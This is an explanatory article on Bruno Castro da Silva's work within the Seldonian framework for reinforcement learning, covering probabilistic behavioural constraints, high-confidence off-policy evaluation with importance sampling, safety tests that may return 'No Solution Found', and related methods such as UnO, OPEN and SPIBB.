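# Bruno Castro da Silva and Seldonian reinforcement learning

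## Castro da Silva's part in the Seldonian framework

Bruno Castro da Silva is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards and penalties. In 2019 Philip Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues presented Seldonian algorithms in the *Science* paper *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. A Seldonian algorithm lets its user define unacceptable behaviour and cap the probability that the algorithm returns a solution showing it. When the data cannot support that guarantee, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The idea came from Thomas. Castro da Silva worked mainly on the experiments in regression (predicting a number from data), although his field is reinforcement learning.

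### Career and aims

Castro da Silva took his first two degrees at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Brazil, where he published early papers on traffic lights and on learning in environments that change over time. He then moved to Amherst for a doctorate under Andrew Barto, who also supervised Thomas's doctorate and who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning. Castro da Silva finished in 2014 by his own account, though the year is listed as 2015 on his old laboratory's alumni page. After a postdoctoral post at MIT, he became a professor at UFRGS, and he was still there when the *Science* paper appeared. He returned to Amherst as an assistant professor in 2021, according to his UMass Amherst profile. He and Thomas now direct the Autonomous Learning Laboratory, which Barto founded and which concentrates on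 AI safety, reinforcement learning and their overlap.

His personal page, *Bruno Castro da Silva*, lists AI safety among his interests. His ultimate goal is to build the tools that would let people use reinforcement learning widely, at home and at work, "in a safe way, and with as little human intervention as possible". He names two problems to solve along the way: how an algorithm can break a complex task into simpler parts and learn a reusable skill for each, and how to ensure that those skills meet a user's safety requirements with high probability. The second is almost word for word the Seldonian requirement.

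He has said less about safety in the press. In a 2025 university feature, UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society*, he predicted that robots will gradually replace employees in many jobs while creating new kinds of work, and he described research on transferring knowledge from one task to another. The remarks on safety in that feature come from Thomas and from Scott Niekum, a third former student of Barto's. Thomas also runs the website that explains Seldonian algorithms to the public. In *Authors of Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, he warns that the site's views are his own and that his co-authors may not share them. Castro da Silva's own page and papers are therefore the safest guide to his views on AI safety.

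### Policies, histories and returns

A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a good *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running a policy once produces a *history*, the record of situations, actions and rewards. The *return* is a number that scores the whole history, usually the sum of its rewards. Both the policy and the world involve chance, so the same policy can produce a good history on one run and a poor one on another. The algorithm therefore tries to raise the expected return, the average over all the histories that a policy might produce.

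For example, a policy can set the dose of insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. Each day is one history, and the reward falls as blood sugar moves away from its target. Nobody can label each meal with the correct dose, as a teacher can label a handwritten letter. As Thomas put it in the university's feature, "we just know how good the outcome is".

Running a policy is the obvious way to find out how good it is, but this is more dangerous with a patient than in a board game, where a bad policy only loses the game. A policy that sets a patient's doses too high causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can bring on confusion, coma and even death. Penalising hypoglycaemia in the reward does not remove the problem, because an algorithm that learns by trial receives the penalty only after the patient has had the overdose.

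A more careful algorithm can learn from histories generated by the *current policy*, the one already in use. It then has to evaluate a new policy using histories from the current one, and when there are few histories, a harmful policy may look good by chance. In the simulated insulin experiment of 2019, a conventional algorithm using such histories often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

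### What the standard approach asks of the user

Most machine learning starts from one formula. Among the solutions θ in a feasible set Θ, the algorithm should find the one that maximises an objective f:

argmax f(θ), over θ ∈ Θ

In reinforcement learning, θ is a policy and f is its expected return. In regression, θ is a prediction rule and f is usually its negative mean squared error. The algorithm can only estimate f from data.

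A user who wants to forbid some behaviour can write the prohibition into Θ or into f. Excluding bad solutions from Θ requires knowing in advance which ones are bad, and nobody can tell from the weights of a neural network that controls a robot whether the robot will injure someone. The user can instead subtract a penalty for the behaviour in f, but then somebody has to choose the penalty's weight, λ.

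Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example about job applicants in two groups of equal size. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. With unlimited data, the ordinary least-squares line for predicting aptitude from résumé score is ŷ = ⅔x. The average applicant in A has a résumé score of 1 and gets a prediction of ⅔, which is a third of a point too low. The average applicant in B gets −⅔, which is a third too high. The errors therefore favour group B by 0.67 points, on a scale where aptitudes mostly run from −3 to 3.

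The gap between the two groups' average errors arises because minimising squared error and equalising those averages are different goals. The common causes of unfairness are absent here: the line takes no account of group membership, neither group is a minority, and the records contain no bias. More data would not help. A penalty can close the gap, but in this example it took a λ of about 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. The researchers found that value by simulating many training sets, which a real user could not do. Even with a well-chosen λ, a rule may by chance look fair on a small sample and turn out unfair on new applicants.

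### The Seldonian optimisation problem

The framework changes what the formula ranges over. Instead of a search for the best solution, the designer faces a search for the best *algorithm*:

argmax f(a), over a ∈ A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, n

D is the data, a is an algorithm, a(D) is the solution it returns from D, and f now scores algorithms. Each pair (gᵢ, δᵢ) is a *behavioural constraint*. The function gᵢ measures some undesirable behaviour, where a value of zero or less is acceptable, and δᵢ is the permitted probability of failure. For the job applicants, g could be the absolute difference between the groups' average errors, minus ε, the largest difference the user will tolerate.

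The probability is over possible training sets, since a particular solution either violates the constraint or doesn't. If someone drew a great many training sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ per cent of the solutions it returned would be unacceptable. Each constraint holds separately with its own probability, so a user who needs two of them to hold together has to combine them into a single g.

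The Seldonian framework constrains the algorithm, so its guarantee applies to whatever solution the algorithm finally returns and accounts for errors made during the search. Thomas and colleagues consider two simpler formulations and reject both. The first requires a given solution to be safe with probability 1 − δ, which achieves nothing because a fixed solution's probability of being safe is either 0 or 1. The second admits every solution that passes a test at confidence 1 − δ, but errors accumulate as the algorithm searches. The probability of ending up with an unsafe solution can reach δ times the number of solutions, up to a maximum of 1, so with δ at 0.05, twenty solutions are enough to make the guarantee worthless.

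This also moves the burden from the user to the designer. Because the constraint determines which algorithms are acceptable, the designer must satisfy it for a whole class of possible definitions of g before anyone uses the algorithm. The user then supplies a g and a δ without having to know the value of g for any solution. In the reinforcement learning version, a doctor could mark the past histories that contain a bad outcome, and the constraint would rule out any new policy that makes such outcomes more frequent than they are under the current one.

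The user still has to choose ε and δ. Thomas and colleagues argue that ε is much easier to choose than λ, because ε is in units the user already understands, while the right λ depends on a prediction error the user does not yet know. This argument is persuasive when the harm is easy to measure. When it isn't, the hard part is writing g at all, which the user also has to do.

The authors acknowledge that the framework does not address the problem of giving machines morality or human-like values, or prevent harms that the user never considered. For example, a clinic that sets a constraint on low blood sugar gets no protection from a side effect that nobody thought to specify.

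The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human. According to Thomas in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, the laws fail because they require certainty, and robots that can never be sure of doing no harm end up unable to act. Seldon reasons about safety in terms of probability, and the framework's constraints are also probabilistic.

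### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Finding the best algorithm as defined by the formula is generally infeasible, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian* if it satisfies the behavioural constraints and tries to do well on f, even if it is not the best.

Satisfying the constraints usually takes a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard example. For m independent samples that lie within a range of width b, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

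sample average + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

This holds whatever distribution the samples come from, but the margin is conservative because it depends on the widest range the samples could cover, not on how tightly they cluster. Some problems would therefore need an impractical amount of data before a Seldonian algorithm could return a solution.

A *quasi-Seldonian* algorithm uses an approximate bound in its place, such as the one from Student's t-test:

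sample average + t·s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the sample and t a number from a statistical table. Take 1,000 samples between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ at 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 0.039, and the t-test adds about 0.005. But the t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which for real data is only roughly true, and so the guarantee is only roughly true as well. Thomas and colleagues point out that high-risk medical research relies on the same approximation. They also ask designers to state such assumptions openly, and not to relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the assumption holds.

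### Who did what

The *Science* paper carries a statement of each author's contribution. Thomas conceived the idea, with early guidance from Barto. Thomas and Emma Brunskill, of Stanford University, developed the formal framework. All the authors except Barto designed and ran the experiments and analysed the data, with a division of labour:

| Experiments | Authors who focused on them |
|---|---|
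| Regression | Thomas and Castro da Silva |
| Classification | Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun |
| Reinforcement learning | Thomas and Brunskill |

All six wrote and edited the manuscript. The statement does not credit Castro da Silva with the idea or its formalisation, and others did most of the work on the insulin experiment. He was also not an author of the 2015 algorithms for safe policy improvement that began this line of research, which Thomas wrote with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh. He joined before the *Science* version was developed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) had already presented the optimisation problem and the regression and insulin experiments. That preprint does not include the classification experiment, and Giguere and Brun are not among its four authors.

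The regression experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their grades in the first three semesters of university from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the site that Thomas runs. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 with approximately 95 per cent probability, and neither ever returned No Solution Found.

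The students were real, but no university used these predictions to admit or reject anyone, and the authors offer all their applications "only as proof of principle". The result also depends on the chosen g, which compares average *errors*, so a rule may still predict lower grades for one group if that group's actual grades are lower. Someone who wanted equal average predictions would need a different constraint.

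Castro da Silva has continued to work on Seldonian algorithms and has also published papers on evaluating policies from old data. In 2022 he co-authored *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, on keeping a guarantee valid when the population an algorithm is used on differs from the one that supplied the data. In 2023 he helped present the Seldonian Toolkit, software for building Seldonian algorithms. Researchers at UMass Amherst have since applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which treats helpfulness and harmlessness separately and places the probabilistic guarantee on harmlessness.

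## Estimating a new policy's performance from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's expected return from histories that other policies produced, usually the current one. Because such an estimate may be too high by chance, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower bound on the expected return that is correct with a probability the user chooses, such as 95 per cent. An algorithm may return a new policy only if the policy passes a safety test, which uses this bound. Castro da Silva later co-wrote papers that extend high-confidence off-policy evaluation to properties of the return other than its average, and to environments that change over time.

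### Importance sampling

The method reweights each history by how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it. Two kinds of probability determine how likely a history is: the policy's probability of choosing each action, and the world's probability of responding as it did. The world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel when one divides the new policy's figure by the current one's. What remains is the *importance weight*:

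w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_current(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the product runs over every step t of the history. Computing the product requires only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the patient. The *importance-weighted return* is w times the history's return, where returns are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The estimate is the average importance-weighted return over all the histories.

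Suppose that each history contains a single choice between A and B:

| Action | Return | Current policy | New policy | Weight | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The current policy's expected return is 0.44 and the new one's is 0.5. Histories from the current policy contain A 80 per cent of the time, so their weighted returns average 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. This matches the new policy's expected return, without anyone having to run that policy. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over all the sets of histories the current policy might have produced, though it may be too high or too low on any one set.

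This fails if the new policy takes actions that the current one never takes. If the current policy had always chosen A, every weight would be 0.5 and every weighted return 0.2. The estimate would be 0.3 too low, which is the amount B contributes. Because no return is below zero, a missing contribution can only lower the estimate, and Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds. The bound becomes less useful, though, because a good policy that relies on untried actions will look poor.

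### How the weights grow

Hoeffding's inequality can turn the estimate into a lower bound. If the user knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1, a weighted return could be as high as 2.5. With n histories, an observed average of 0.5 and δ at 0.05, the bound is

0.5 − 2.5√(ln 20 / 2n)

The bound is about 0.19 with 100 histories and 0.47 with 10,000, so only the larger sample justifies replacing a policy whose performance is 0.44. The bound exceeds 0.44 at around 2,600 histories.

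Now suppose each history contains ten such choices, and the return is the average of the ten payments. The two policies are still worth 0.44 and 0.5, but a history's weight is now the product of the weights of its ten choices. A history with ten Bs has a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The current policy produces such a history only about once in ten million runs, but its weight determines Hoeffding's margin. With 10,000 histories the margin is about 117, on returns that run from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.06, the gap between the policies, would require about 38 billion histories.

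Part of this comes from Hoeffding's inequality being conservative, but the weights also vary widely. Their average stays at 1 while their standard deviation rises from 0.75 for one choice to about 9.3 for ten. A typical history, with eight As and two Bs, has a weight of only 0.15, so a few histories with large weights largely determine the estimate. Researchers call this the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which the problem occurs even with good data. A policy that acts uniformly at random tries everything, and a moderately large set of its histories should be enough to evaluate any other policy. Yet the variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially with the horizon when the policy being evaluated is deterministic.

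### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues dealt with the long tail by cutting it off. Their concentration inequality replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Lowering the largest values can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the original one. If the truncated values have average Ȳ and standard deviation s, the bound is

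Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)

The bound no longer depends on the largest possible weight, and c appears only in a term that shrinks quickly as n grows. Setting c too low discards too much of the average, and setting it too high makes the margin wide again. The guarantee also requires choosing c without looking at the histories used to compute the bound, so the method sets aside a twentieth of the data for that choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents the truncated bound, with that condition, as a "safety certificate".

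The inequality requires the histories to be independent and the returns to be non-negative, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Thomas and colleagues tested it on 100,000 histories of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. A weighted return could have exceeded a billion, though the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a quantity that cannot be negative, while the truncated bound was 0.154.

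In a second paper that year, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared this inequality with Student's t-test and the BCa bootstrap, two approximate methods that need less data. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which becomes reasonable only with many histories, especially when the returns have long tails. The *BCa bootstrap* (for "bias-corrected and accelerated") estimates the distribution of that average by drawing 2,000 new samples from the observed weighted returns, with replacement, and averaging each one. It then corrects for bias and skew and takes the bound from the low end of those averages. This method assumes that the observed sample represents the distribution it came from reasonably well. An algorithm that relies on either method is quasi-Seldonian.

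The one-choice example shows what the stronger assumption buys. These figures suppose that the sample has the average and the standard deviation it should have, which are both 0.5:

| Method | Bound from 100 histories | Bound from 10,000 | Histories needed to pass 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.19 | 0.47 | about 2,600 |
| Truncation, with c = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.49 | about 890 |
| t-test | 0.42 | 0.49 | about 190 |

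To see how often each method errs, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed 95 per cent lower bounds on its known mean. They used between 20 and 2,000 samples and repeated the test 100,000 times. A 95 per cent bound may be wrong up to 5 per cent of the time. The concentration inequality's bound was never wrong, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent with few samples and approached 5 per cent as the number of samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

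That is encouraging for the bootstrap, but the gamma distribution they used varies much less, relative to its mean, than the weights that long histories produce. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 times its mean, while the ratio for the ten-choice weights above is more than nine. Error rates could be quite different on data that variable.

Even the truncated bound needs a lot of data when rewards are rare. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* uses a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps and earned a reward for each click. The current policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per history and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12 per cent. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the new policy was any better took 2 million histories. A diabetes clinic could not collect that many, though the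 website could because it had several hundred thousand visitors a day.

### Beyond the average

An expected return can hide the outcomes that matter most. For example, two insulin policies may have the same average return even though one of them produces a few disastrous days. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues set out to estimate and bound the whole distribution of returns in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). Yash Chandak of the University of Massachusetts is the first author, and his five co-authors include Castro da Silva, Brunskill and Thomas.

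Ordinary importance sampling gets only the mean right. In the one-choice example the weighted returns are 0.25 and 1.5, whereas the new policy's actual returns would be 0.4 and 0.6. The 2021 method, UnO, leaves the returns alone and applies the weights to a count. For any value ν, it estimates the probability that the new policy's return is at most ν as

F̂(ν) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ wᵢ · 1[Gᵢ ≤ ν]

where Gᵢ is the return of history i and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With ν at 0.4, only the A histories count, and the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is indeed how often the new policy would choose A.

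To get guarantees, UnO bounds this probability at several chosen values of ν, for instance with the 2015 truncation method, and divides δ among the bounds. A cumulative probability never falls as ν rises, so the bounds at those points also limit the curve between them. Together they form a band that contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can then find the worst mean, median, variance or *conditional value at risk* (the average return over some worst fraction of histories) of any curve that fits inside the band. Because these worst-case values all come from the same band, they are all valid bounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

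Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid-navigation problem in which the policy had only partial information about its situation. Although UnO is a general method, its guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those of the specialised 2015 method, and its bounds on the variance often needed only a tenth of the data that an earlier specialised bound required. Bounds on the variance and on the worst outcomes, which are usually the concern of a safety test, still took more histories to tighten than bounds on the median. A bootstrap version of UnO gave much tighter results but without the guarantee.

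UnO keeps the main weaknesses of importance sampling. Its variance grows exponentially with the horizon, and the current policy must have a reasonable chance of doing anything the new one might do. It also needs the probability with which the current policy chose each recorded action. Software can log these probabilities, but a doctor's notes do not contain them. In some settings they can be estimated from the data, but the guarantee is then lost.

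### Reducing the variance

Castro da Silva later worked on the variance directly. *Abstract Reward Processes* (Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that sorts situations into a small number of groups and builds a simple model of how a history moves between them under the new policy. Importance weights correct the counts that go into the model. Because the model carries the effects of early actions forward, the weights can cover just the last few steps. In the ten-choice example, keeping only the last three ratios would reduce the largest weight from about 9,500 to about 16. The estimate still converges on the true value as data accumulate, provided the last few groups contain enough information to predict the next one.

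They compared this framework, STAR, with existing methods in twelve cases. On a simulator of sepsis treatment built from intensive-care records, the best version of STAR reduced 747 situations to 16 groups, and its errors were about a tenth of the best competitor's. The best version outperformed the existing methods in all twelve cases, and the median version did so in seven. However, the researchers picked the best version by comparing each version's estimates with the true answer, which a hospital would not have. Researchers do not yet have a principled way to choose the grouping in advance, and STAR's theorems concern convergence with unlimited data, so they do not provide the lower bound that a safety test needs.

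In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) produce confidence intervals from a model. They estimate how the world responds to each action, generate new histories from that estimate and measure how much the evaluation varies between them. They can also use incomplete histories, because the model requires only individual steps. The method covers problems with a finite list of situations and actions. Its intervals are valid in the limit of large samples, so a safety test built on them would be quasi-Seldonian. Wang and colleagues consider the 2015 bounds often too conservative and high-confidence evaluation still "relatively underdeveloped".

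Such models work best when the data record everything about the present that affects the future. When they don't, the variance of general-purpose methods still tends to grow exponentially with the horizon, as *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes. Medical records are probably incomplete in this way, since a blood-sugar reading captures only part of a patient's condition.

### When the future differs from the past

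All three bounds of 2015 assume *stationarity*, meaning that the same action in the same situation has the same chance of each outcome in future as it had in the data, and that histories begin in the same range of situations. Thomas and colleagues warn in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that the guarantee is only approximate if this is false. They add that the error from the t-test's assumption of normality may then be minor by comparison. More past data will not fix this, because a bound can be very tight around an outdated value.

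UnO offers two partial remedies. If the world may change abruptly, the user can state how far the distribution of returns might shift, and the method widens its band by that amount. The user cannot estimate this shift from the old data. If the change is gradual, UnO fits a trend and projects it forward. Chandak and colleagues tested this on a simulated recommender whose users' interests drifted over 1,000 histories. Once the drift was fast enough, the ordinary bounds failed to contain the next history's true distribution. The trend-fitting version was more accurate, though its guarantee is approximate. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, 2025) uses recurring patterns, such as seasons, weekdays and holidays, to estimate how a policy will do next month.

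A policy can also change the world it acts in. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023), which Castro da Silva also co-authored, illustrates this with a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a return of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's return for both. Running is better on any single day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep recommending it while the damage accumulates.

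Their method, OPEN, first uses importance sampling to estimate what the new policy would have earned on each past day, then studies how those estimates change from one day to the next. But the current policy's actions caused the recorded changes. If the robot mostly ran and wore out its motors, the returns from walking will have fallen too, and extending that trend would wrongly suggest that walking wears out the motors. OPEN applies a second importance weight to correct for this. It also smooths each day's estimate by predicting it from the previous day's, because noise in the estimates would otherwise make the trend look flatter than it is, even with unlimited data. OPEN assumes that performance will keep changing in the same way and that past performance is enough to predict how it will change.

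The team tested OPEN on the robot, a mountain car whose engine wears down, a diabetes simulator in which the patient's body varied over time, and air ambulance dispatch. It generally predicted future performance better than methods that ignored change or accounted only for change from outside causes. It did so even in the diabetes simulation, where the changes did not depend on the treatment. When the environment changed quickly, though, its estimates sometimes varied so much that the overall error was still large.

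OPEN gives a single estimate with no confidence bound, and the paper introducing it states that "using it as-is in safety critical settings would be irresponsible". Someone whose policy changes the patient or machine it acts on must therefore choose between a bound that assumes nothing changes and a forecast that allows for change but has no bound.

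## Choosing a new policy or returning No Solution Found

An algorithm has to find a promising policy before it can use a lower bound to test it. If it searches and tests on the same histories, the bound no longer holds with the stated probability. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues solved this problem by reserving most of the data for a single safety test. Many later Seldonian algorithms have kept this design, including the one in the toolkit that Castro da Silva helped present in 2023.

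### The 2015 algorithm

The user supplies a set of histories, a floor for the new policy's expected return, and δ, the permitted probability of returning a policy below that floor. In the experiments the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the histories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for one candidate policy, using only the training set.
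3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return from the test set, at confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

The search looks for a policy that should perform well and pass the test. For each policy it tries, it predicts the lower bound that the test set will give, allowing for the test set's size. If the predicted bound reaches the floor, the policy's score is its estimated return; otherwise, its score is the predicted bound. The search therefore prefers a policy that will probably pass over one that has a higher estimated return but will probably fail.

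In the ten-choice example from the previous section, the current policy chooses B 20 per cent of the time and is worth 0.44, which serves as the floor. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 histories are in the test set, and the sample's average and standard deviation match their expected values. A policy that chooses B half the time is worth 0.5, but the t-test gives it a lower bound of only about 0.40, which is below the floor. A policy that chooses B 40 per cent of the time is worth 0.48 and gets a bound of about 0.45, so it is the better candidate.

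### Why the safety test needs its own data

Each policy an algorithm tests on the same data adds another chance of error, so even a search that considered only two could err with probability 2δ. A real search considers far more and tends to pick policies that look good by chance. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. Reserving the test set avoids it because the algorithm chooses its candidate before using the test histories, so only one policy could pass by luck, however long the search took.

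Splitting the data increases the number of histories the algorithm needs. In the one-choice example, the truncated bound needed about 890 histories to show that the new policy was better. Since only four-fifths of the histories are used in the test, the whole algorithm would need about 1,110. Not every Seldonian algorithm needs this extra data. The one in the insulin experiment tests 27 options without a split.

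A small training set can also lead to overfitting, where the search finds a policy that suits the peculiarities of a few histories and then fails the test. This is safe but wasteful. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer a version that keeps the candidate close to the initial policy by mixing the two:

mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × initial policy

If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy's probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm sets α by cross-validation, repeatedly choosing a policy using one part of the training set and scoring it on the rest.

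### Daedalus

Daedalus, which Thomas and colleagues named after the mythical craftsman who urged his son Icarus to be cautious, repeats the algorithm as new data arrive. It keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the initial one. In each round, it runs the policy on the list with the best estimated return, adds a fifth of the new histories to the training set and the rest to the test set, and searches for a new candidate. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

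The guarantee applies to each round separately, so errors can accumulate over rounds as well. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the probability of at least one failure in k runs can reach kδ. (The 2015 paper gives 2δ for k rounds, apparently a slip.)

Emptying the test set throws away useful data, so a variant called Daedalus2 keeps it. The old test results helped decide which policy ran next, and that policy's histories then shaped the next candidate. Daedalus2 also uses the test histories to rank the policies on its list. Later candidates are therefore tested on data that influenced their selection. The rationale is that the resulting bias should be small and the benefit of a growing test set large. Even with the strict truncated bound, Daedalus2 keeps its full guarantee only until the first change of policy.

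### How much data the experiments needed

All the experiments used δ = 0.05. On mountain car, a single run of the algorithm with the truncated bound improved the policy when it had 900 histories, and cross-validation reduced this to 400. With 50 histories and no cross-validation, it never changed the policy. With 5,000 histories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues then ran Daedalus2 on mountain car, on a four-by-four grid that the program had to cross from corner to corner, and on a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data. With the bootstrap, it could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 histories. With 200 mountain car histories and either of the approximate bounds, a single run reached an average return of about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2, which repeats the process, reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each improved policy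 generates data about better ways of acting, which makes further improvements easier to prove. On the grid, *conservative policy iteration*, an older method whose performance improves steadily in theory, needed more histories than the researchers' plots covered to make even one change.

Daedalus2 never accepted a bad policy on the grid or in the marketing problem. On mountain car it did so less than 0.6 per cent of the time, well below the 5 per cent allowed. The shortcut of reusing test data therefore did little visible harm. But the marketing results average only ten runs, and a method that failed 5 per cent of the time would still have about a 60 per cent chance of no failures in ten runs.

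### When the algorithm returns No Solution Found

NSF has two basic causes. There may be too little data to establish that a candidate is acceptable, or the user may have asked for something impossible, such as satisfying two conflicting definitions of fairness. The Seldonian Toolkit does not report which cause applies. A poor candidate can also fail when another policy would have passed, so NSF does not prove that no safe improvement exists.

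*Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), by Austin Hoag, James Kostas, Castro da Silva, Thomas and Brun, gives an example with invented data on house prices. The constraint required predictions to be similarly accurate in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model that violated the constraint. The Seldonian algorithm returned NSF until it had about 1,000 data points. After that, its models never violated the constraint, although they were less accurate overall. The paper presents the toolkit as a usable implementation of an existing algorithm, with an interface for writing constraints and a library for comparing methods.

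The current policy normally stays in use after the algorithm returns NSF. The framework defines g(NSF) as 0 so that returning NSF always counts as acceptable. This makes sense in the reinforcement learning version, where Thomas and colleagues define g as the increase in undesirable behaviour over the current policy, because keeping that policy causes no increase.

The convention is harder to justify when g contains a fixed limit. Suppose a university sets the limit at 0.05 grade points, but the errors of its current rule differ by 0.3 between men and women. Returning NSF then leaves an unacceptable rule in place and still counts as a success. Other applications have no existing system to keep, and Seldonian algorithms may not suit them, according to the toolkit's overview.

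Falling back on a conventional algorithm after NSF would defeat the purpose. Together, the two algorithms would return an untested policy whenever the evidence was too weak to support a tested one. In the house-price example, this would mean using a constraint-violating model whenever data are scarce. Changing the settings and trying again is also risky, because each attempt is another chance to pass the safety test by luck.

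### What δ does not promise

δ limits the probability that a run ends with an unsafe policy, and runs that end in NSF count as safe. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run an algorithm on their own data with δ at 0.05, and only 100 of them get a new policy. The guarantee allows about 50 of the 1,000 runs to end badly, and all 50 would be among the 100 clinics that changed their treatment. Half of the returned policies could therefore be unsafe.

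The proportion of returned policies that are unsafe can be even higher. If every candidate were slightly unsafe, the test could let up to 5 per cent of them through, and every policy the algorithm returned would be unsafe. The low error rates in the 2015 experiments suggest that results are often much better than this. But setting δ to 0.05 does not guarantee that at most 5 per cent of *returned* policies will be unsafe. If the algorithm returned a policy in a tenth of cases, that guarantee would require a δ of 0.005, and the stricter test would make new policies rarer.

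A policy with an acceptable average can still produce bad days, so δ is not the probability that a patient comes to harm. The guarantee also assumes that the data have not been tampered with. According to the Seldonian Toolkit, an attacker who corrupts even a few data points can make these algorithms extremely unsafe, particularly in reinforcement learning.

### Reverting only where data are thin

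The 2015 safety test accepts or rejects a whole policy, even if only a few of its actions lack evidence. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed SPIBB, which reverts to the current policy only for those actions. If an action appears in the data fewer than a threshold number of times in a given situation, the new policy copies the current policy's probability for that action. Otherwise, it chooses what looks best in a model estimated from the data.

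Suppose doctors currently give treatments X, Y and Z to 50, 30 and 20 per cent of similar patients, and the records contain few cases of Z. SPIBB would still give Z to 20 per cent, and would give the remaining 80 per cent whichever of X and Y looked better.

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with the 2015 method and others on randomly generated problems, and found that SPIBB did better both on average and in its worst runs. However, they reported the 2015 method's results at its best-performing setting, δ = 0.9, so the comparison does not show how that method performs when the user allows it to fail only 5 per cent of the time.

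SPIBB also avoids importance sampling, and with it the curse of horizon. But its guarantee covers only problems with a finite number of situations, and the theory sets a very high threshold for how often an action must be observed in a situation before the policy may depart from the current one. In the researchers' grid of 25 squares with four actions, where each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent, the threshold is about 8 million observations of an action in a given square if returns are at most 1 in size, the tolerated loss is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. In practice they treat the threshold as a setting to tune, so the user has to find a value that is high enough for safety and low enough to permit improvement.

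### Later uses in teamwork and language models

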